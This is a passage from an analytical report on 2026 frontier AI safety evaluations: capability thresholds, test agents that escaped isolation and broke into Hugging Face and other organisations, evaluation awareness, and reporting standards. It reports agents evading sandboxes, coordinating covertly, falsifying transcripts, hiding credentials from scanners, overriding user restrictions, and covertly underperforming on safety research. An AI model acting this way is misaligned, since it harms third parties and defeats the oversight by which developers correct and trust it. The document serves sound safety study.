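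Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, judging from her colleagues' report and the company's policy.

There were some arguments for Anthropic's position. Its best estimate was below two, and part of the acceleration came from causes other than AI. METR's figure also included Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the older Model 3. METR had briefly tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released version. METR found that it improved substantially on Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research problems, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

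The day after the release, Anthropic gave a different answer in an update to its S-1, the filing in which a company preparing to sell shares to the public tells US investors about its business and risks. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had determined that it met the AI research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

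The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, so Anthropic can meet the threshold before any model has produced a doubling. That is sensible for an early warning because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that the warning had not been triggered, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the S-1 alone.

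Anthropic also told investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and might do so again. Bova and colleagues predict this kind of late detection. A company can tell that its pace has changed only after building several models at the new pace, and by then those models are already speeding up work on their successors. The company can give earlier warning only if it is willing to declare, based on a forecast, that the threshold has been crossed.

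### OpenAI's rating for self-improvement

In the same month, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. OpenAI's levels differ from Anthropic's threshold. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defined a High model as one with an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way for a model to reach Critical was to produce a full generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

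The High level is closer to an early warning, because OpenAI can assess how useful an assistant is before the whole company speeds up. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves, which is relevant evidence. But OpenAI must judge what counts as a very capable engineer, much as Anthropic's 16 employees had to judge what counts as an entry-level researcher. A fivefold speed-up in AI research is easier to recognise, but it would cut eight months' notice of any other danger to about seven weeks.

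## Break-ins during testing in 2026

Most of the dangers that developers have warned about have not yet caused severe harm, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings were right. The break-ins of 2026, in which models under test entered the systems of real organisations, allow a more direct check because outsiders can compare what happened with what the developers had published.

### The attack on Hugging Face

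Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. It had left out many of the safeguards its customers' models have in order to measure the models' full abilities.

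Some of the agents got onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running an internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part.

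OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could turn the flaw in question into an attack. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

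OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack made up 22% of all 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. In a cyber test, a task with no solution can lead a persistent model to look for one somewhere it shouldn't, whereas errors in a mathematics test, such as those Epoch found in FrontierMath, only distort the scores.

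One agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then talked itself out of the objection, while others refused to take part, so the agents did not simply mistake Hugging Face for part of the test. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The broad account is well supported, but the exact numbers are less certain.

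### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. On May 26, agents in a training run reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of a software service inside OpenAI, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped.

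The service crashed on July 4 because of the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken over the service, and the responders took it offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, four days before the attack.

People at OpenAI had therefore seen the most important behaviour about 46 days before the attack, which was plenty of time to stop a test. But the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

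The company also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the attack.

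Training had made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools did not work, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI later measured how often this happened and found that the rate had risen during a run. Measuring it during training would have given OpenAI a warning before ExploitGym began.

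### What OpenAI and METR had published

Two days before the attack, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol below the Critical level for cyberattack. In tests, Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion in a preview of the card on June 26, the day agents took control of a service inside the company.

This conclusion may have been right about Sol, because the internal model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. One Sol agent repeated another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but repeating an attack is easier than devising one. The main test behind OpenAI's conclusion measured how well Sol could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, not what hundreds of agents with different tasks could do by pooling their discoveries. The card also covered only the models OpenAI was about to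 release, so it gave the public no information about the more dangerous internal model.

The card was more useful on how Sol tends to behave. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions using Sol and found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In real use inside the company, Sol had wiped three virtual machines that the user had not named and had used login credentials without permission. OpenAI said such behaviour was still rare, and advised people to supervise Sol's work on long coding tasks.

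Before he could use the model, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *GPT-5.6*, from the card alone, that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. An attentive reader could therefore have learned in early July that Sol sometimes broke rules to finish a task. But nothing suggested that agents were already doing this together and on a large scale.

On June 26, METR (2026) had reported detecting cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. It also called the misbehaviour "a reassuring sign", arguing that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave part of the credit to OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its models' internal use.

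The argument depends on the monitors running wherever the models do, and OpenAI was not running them on its cyber tests. METR's reassurance was too strong for what it could see from outside, but it identified the right weakness when it pointed out that, without deep access to a developer's internal systems, nobody could check whether models were learning to evade the monitors.

On July 20, OpenAI disclosed another set of incidents in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had misbehaved in ways the company's pre-release tests had not captured. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would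 not detect it.

OpenAI had paused the model's use, added safeguards and restored access several weeks before it told the public. The GitHub post had been visible all along. The result it described beat the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used for its expenditure horizon, and other entrants, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, built on it. They could see the result but not that the model had broken out of its test environment to publish it.

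In the July 20 post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. The statement was about staff use of that model, but on the same day the company found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face would not have learned that it was a target from an earlier account of the GitHub case, but other developers might have searched their own records sooner, as OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led them to do the next day.

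### Discovery and disclosure

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had carried out the attack. Anthropic then looked through the records of its own cyber tests and disclosed on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, dates the break-ins to between April and July.

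Axios reports that Meta, too, said after the attack that its models had broken into real systems during testing. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had breached an Australian government website and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images online. Neither outlet says when these events happened or when the companies discovered them, so those dates are missing from the table.

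| Event | When it happened | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | July 11–13 | By Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI found its own role on July 20 | July 20 | By Hugging Face on July 16; by OpenAI on July 21 |
| Break-ins at three organisations by Claude models | April to July | In Anthropic's review after July 21 | By July 31 | July 30 |
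| Break-ins by Meta's models | – | – | – | By August 26 |
| Breach of an Australian government website by OpenAI agents | – | – | – | September |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, one day after discovering it, but took longer to discover it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the discovery came two days later, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems in activity that was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

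Hugging Face had itself noticed the attack, but victims can't be relied on to do so. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations Claude entered had not noticed. At least three months passed between the first of these break-ins and Anthropic's announcement. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken even longer to look for break-ins.

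Such events can also be very rare in the records. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found about one incident per 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of including one. The true rate must have varied greatly between tests, because the break-ins could happen only where a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

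The table probably leaves out many less serious cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. In an initial check of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. Developers and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions, according to the Free Press Journal, which cites Axios. Most are not known to have caused harm, and many remain unpublished.

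### Whether the Critical rating came in time

On August 7, 25 days after the attack ended, OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so the threshold did not warn of the attack. The attack may not have prompted the rating either, since OpenAI based it mainly on separate tests of Astra, a different model from the two that entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI had some evidence about models related to Astra before August. On July 19, agents running another internal model from the same family gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This was 19 days before OpenAI's first statement about Critical. The evidence was weaker than a complete attack from scratch would have been, because the agents relied partly on material that earlier agents had left behind.

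The High rating in February was an earlier warning, more than five months before the attack. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model rated High before release, not during development. OpenAI could therefore test models internally with fewer protections, even though it had recognised that similar models could be dangerous in customers' hands.

It's debatable whether the attack itself reached the Critical level, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds close to that definition. But the agents used credentials already exposed on the internet, and the attack took hundreds of them working together over several days. The framework defines the level by what a model can do, and has no rule for rating a model that becomes much more capable when many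 copies cooperate.

### Follow-up tests

AISI later tested whether models would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

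Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra may have been more inclined to attack or more likely to succeed when it tried. Either explanation is worrying, because the victim suffers the same damage.

Behaviour this common is easy to detect if evaluators look for it. At Sol's rate, 46 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack, and at Astra's rate, nine would. A developer could run a test like this early in development at little cost. AISI's result became public on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late to inform customers' first decisions about whether to use the model.

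### Pauses, a withheld model and new ratings

OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind the attack by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all remaining training and use of the main model. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, cost it money, and covered models that had not taken part in the attack.

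OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at Sol's level or above use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders confirmed that the suspicious activity was real but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the company had classed the alert among the most severe.

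Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on September 20, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards. The harm was far smaller than in July, but the isolation had failed again two months after OpenAI began strengthening it.

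A few days later, OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In this case, testing gave a warning before release and the developer acted on it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new version of Astra.

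*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations, and according to the OECD entry, it also temporarily halted some training. Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for misaligned models (those that act against their developers' or users' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can see that the rating rose but not by how much, because the labels do not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

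### The case that containment failed

Some of this evidence supports a less alarming view: that the tests measured capability well enough, but the developers failed to contain the tests. OpenAI had already rated its models High for cyberattack and had deliberately run them without the safeguards used in customers' models. After the attack, it measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If the rate does fall that much, the attack gives little reason to expect similar attacks from the products people use.

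This view fits Anthropic's incidents best. Valverde reports that the company attributed them to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that left internet access on, not to deliberate attempts to escape. Isolation could have prevented harm, but each model's own behaviour also affected the outcome. Paganini notes that the three Claude models each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

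The attack on Hugging Face is harder to treat as a containment failure alone, because the agents had to defeat the isolation and some continued after recognising that they were exceeding their task. Better isolation would have stopped them without changing what they were trying to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security.

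Containment also depends on capability testing. A developer has to decide how strong a test environment should be before the test shows what the new model can do. It can partly solve this problem by extrapolating from earlier models and leaving a margin, as Google does with its alert thresholds. For OpenAI, that would have meant treating the High rating in February as a reason to strengthen its test environments as well as its products.

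Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in an X post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training and not just before release. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a pre-release test would never have taken place.

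## Models that recognise tests

Testing models earlier in their development helps only if they behave in the tests as they would elsewhere. Otherwise, a dangerous model can look safe. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a few have deliberately scored below their true ability, which is known as sandbagging.

### Why rule-outs suffer more than alarms

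Evaluation awareness mainly weakens tests of a model's propensities. A model may follow the rules in a test because it expects researchers to read the results, and break them when it thinks nobody will. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Argon's reasoning about something it called a "compiler hijack". It concluded that it must not go ahead, because if it did, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would not apply wherever Argon expected no research paper. The passage doesn't prove that Argon would then have gone ahead, since it may have had other reasons not to.

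Capability tests are less reliable when a model deliberately underperforms. Recognising a test does not by itself lower a model's score. The model also needs a reason to underperform, such as an instruction to do so or a goal that a high score would put at risk.

An alarm from a capability test remains valid despite both problems. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it knew that the network was simulated. A failure sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, and it is even harder to interpret when the model may not have tried. Alarms about behaviour are less reliable, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may break rules that it would otherwise respect.

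The value of a clean result depends on the assessment reliability, which is the chance that a test detects a problem that is there. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous problem, and that the test gives a false alarm for 10% of models without one. If *r* is the assessment reliability, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

0.05(1 − *r*) / (0.05(1 − *r*) + 0.95 × 0.9).

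| Assessment reliability | Probability of a problem after a clean result | Probability of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

When the test's reliability falls from 90% to 50%, the probability that a model is dangerous after an alarm drops by about a third, but the probability that it is dangerous after a clean result becomes almost five times as high. If safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 1%, they are worthwhile after an alarm at either reliability, but a clean result makes them unnecessary only at 90%. At 10% reliability the test provides no information, because it raises an alarm as often for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

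Running more tests may not help much. Five clean results from tests with 50% reliability would lower the probability of a problem to about 0.3% if the tests missed problems independently. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so the fifth clean result may add very little to the first.

### How often models recognise tests

Outside testers were already worried in 2025 that models could recognise tests. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deceived people at low rates in Apollo Research's tests, but that Apollo could not rule out that this was partly due to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised it was being tested. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but said it urgently needed to make its test scenarios more realistic. In an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI the same year, the measured rate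 of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The 2026 models recognise tests more often, although each developer measures this differently. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence is mixed on how much Gemini 4 Argon's greater awareness of tests affected its other results. Google examined evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as a separate step in its chemical and biological weapons assessment.

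For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tracks "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A stricter category, "oversight gaming", covers cases in which acting on this reasoning undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to emphasise that the company measures only the metagaming that Astra writes in its chain of thought. The company also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

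Anthropic has published figures on models' awareness of being tested that include awareness a model does not express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on LessWrong, explains how the company gets these figures. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state examines each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made.

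By this measure, 32% of Claude Opus 5's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. The post argues that Anthropic has done little to estimate the direction or size of the effect, and that confusing wording and incomplete results make even the 43% figure hard to interpret.

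Test recognition could have a small or very large effect on how reliable assessments are. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts and a model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts where it doesn't recognise the test. If the model recognises a random 43% of the tests, the audit still has a better than 99% chance of catching the misbehaviour at least once in the other 570 transcripts. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Scenarios that give a model an easy chance to do something terrible are often the most contrived, so the model may recognise exactly those. The audit could then miss the problem completely, even though most of its transcripts looked natural.

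### Deliberate underperformance

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes cases in which GPT-5 deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was less deceptive than OpenAI's earlier o3. The goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced its behaviour, so the tests established that GPT-5 could underperform deliberately but provided little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary capability test.

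To test whether it would notice a model underperforming and evading monitoring, OpenAI instructed Astra to do both, and Astra was able to do so undetected. OpenAI also found that reading Astra's chain of thought is a less dependable way to catch misbehaviour than reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

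OpenAI then found a model underperforming without being asked to, according to the company's account quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks, so they built a coding test with pairs of matched tasks, one presented as safety research and the other as research to improve capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown the effect.

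In most of the sessions that first raised concern, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model may find these tasks "sketchy" but not want to refuse them openly.

This explanation is less alarming than a plan to sabotage safety research, but it doesn't solve the problem for evaluators. Tests of dangerous capabilities also include tasks that a model might treat as suspicious. If the same six-point gap appeared in one of them, a model that could have scored 16% would score 10%, and a developer with an alert threshold of 13% would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. This could happen even if the model had no hostile aim. Developers can reduce the risk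 by testing versions trained not to refuse, as long as that training also removes reluctance that lowers scores without an open refusal.

### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

A developer that argues from several kinds of evidence can depend less on any one test. Anthropic took this approach to misalignment in its August 2026 risk report, which mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to do harm unnoticed. It also claimed that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour in general.

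Anthropic supported the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of the models' actual training, and its alignment tests. From the experiments and the training analysis, it concluded only that hidden misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".

Modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of hidden misalignment, and each of the four kinds of evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were. The probability falls to about 0.3%. Evaluation awareness could undermine the alignment tests, and also the experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests. If both kinds of evidence became worthless, the probability would be about 2.7%, nine times as high. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness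 might be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believed. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak support when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

On October 20, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had also rated the risk as low, up from "very low".

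A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument, but it can't establish whether a model recognised the tests that the argument relies on. If Anthropic overestimated how reliable its assessments were, METR had no separate test results to correct the error. METR's agreement is therefore better evidence that the conclusion follows from Anthropic's findings than that the findings are right. Jurkovic and colleagues began the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

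### Evidence that doesn't rely on the model being unaware

One response is to study models in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. For Astra's release, OpenAI ran the model through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks help make a test convincing, and a sample this large can catch fairly rare behaviour.

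However, monitors flag only the misbehaviour they detect. If they detected half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI found that Astra is less monitorable, so this could have happened, although nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI has also extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This will produce more evidence, but only after release, and models rarely have the opportunity to do catastrophic harm during ordinary work.

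Evaluators can also make the tests more realistic. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, and notes that such evaluations are still at an early stage. Testers can imitate the coding assistant that an AI company uses internally, including its tools, and can go back and try a different message when the model recognises the test. But going back doesn't remove cases where the model becomes suspicious without writing it down, because testers can't see them.

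Measurements of a model's internal state address that weakness because they can detect awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. Evaluators can apply them to whole audits, as Anthropic's 43% figure shows. The next step would be to compare a model's behaviour in matched scenarios when the measurements show awareness and when they don't. If it behaves the same either way, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, awareness does little to distort the test results. Anthropic asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants the model to behave. The comparison would still depend on how accurately the measurements detect awareness.

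Evaluators can check the result of a capability test by training the model further on the task. If a few worked solutions raise the score sharply, the model probably had the skill already, because a few examples are rarely enough to teach it. In an auditing exercise that the UK institute published in December 2025, testers could not reliably identify the models that colleagues had trained to underperform, but further training restored the hidden ability. The method needs correct solutions to train on, so it suits hacking tasks better than tasks involving the new kinds of weapon that CB-2 covers. Long training may also teach the model a new skill, which evaluators could mistake for a hidden one.

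### Whether current models hide dangerous capabilities

Nobody has shown that a current model is hiding a dangerous capability of its own accord. The clearest cases of deliberate underperformance come from tests where people gave the model an instruction or a goal. Astra's poor work on safety research has a less sinister explanation. A developer could reasonably start from a low probability that its model is hiding a dangerous capability, perhaps lower than the 5% in the earlier example.

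thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of how it checked that model's dangerous-capability tests for underperformance and refusals. Anthropic had an AI model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, including some from partly trained versions. The company thought a model was unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it in its reasoning.

The strength of this check depends on how often a transcript reveals a model's decision to underperform. Suppose a model decided to underperform in one test in ten. If 1% of those transcripts revealed the decision, a sample of 1,000 transcripts from all the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one that did. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be about 10%. Mowshowitz objected that developers should not count on models continuing to reveal such decisions, and OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this objection.

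A lack of proof that a model is hiding an ability is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the methods used could have found it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic already apply safeguards against help with known biological weapons, and these would still apply to a model that hid some of this ability. Hidden ability would be a bigger problem for a verdict that still rests on what a model can't do, such as Anthropic's judgement that its models fall short of CB-2. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.1 was holding back when experts found its ideas unoriginal, but a model that was holding back could look much the same.

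## What developers report, and what the law requires

When a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability, outsiders have to judge that conclusion from what the developer publishes. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as scientific experiments, asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In 2025, developers often published a measurement without explaining how it supported their claim.

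### What a useful report contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set out 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

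The developer should begin with the threat model. In one of the standard's invented examples, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and their main obstacle is laboratory technique. A reader who knows this can see why a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant.

The developer should then describe the test, including how many questions it has, what a typical question looks like and how graders marked the answers. The number of questions matters because short tests give imprecise scores. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test of that length, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

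Readers also need to know how hard the developer tried to get a good performance from the model, including which version it tested, which safeguards, tools and prompts it used, and how many attempts it allowed. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

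A comparison with people makes a score easier to interpret, but the developer still has to say what it concludes from the score. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. The developer announces in advance that the model scoring below 60% would be strong evidence that it lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, so more testing would be needed. Readers can then check the developer's conclusion against a rule it chose before it knew the result.

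Some of the criteria relate directly to lead time. Developers should predict how the next models will perform, state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

The standard rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed test. It also covers only benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers had reported their other tests in too little detail for outsiders to interpret the results.

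### Reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two researchers rated the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment. All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they were not neutral about what a report should contain.

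Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to meeting all of these. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19.

Small omissions in a developer's report could hide a warning. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used a harder format that requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone relying on OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. The test's makers published their recommendation to use the harder format only after the report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it.

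Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, which made the model look relatively better. Even so, a reader who saw the human scores would have wanted to know why Google considered the model safe.

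No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the result that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most for early warning, because without that result nobody outside the company can tell whether a model was far below the threshold or almost at it.

Stein-Perlman complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained how its test results showed that its models were below its threshold. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and OpenAI considered the fourth nearly saturated, but it did not explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold without making clear which tests this depended on. In an earlier report, Anthropic had called one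 biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It left this out of the Claude 4 report and wrote only that the models were below the threshold.

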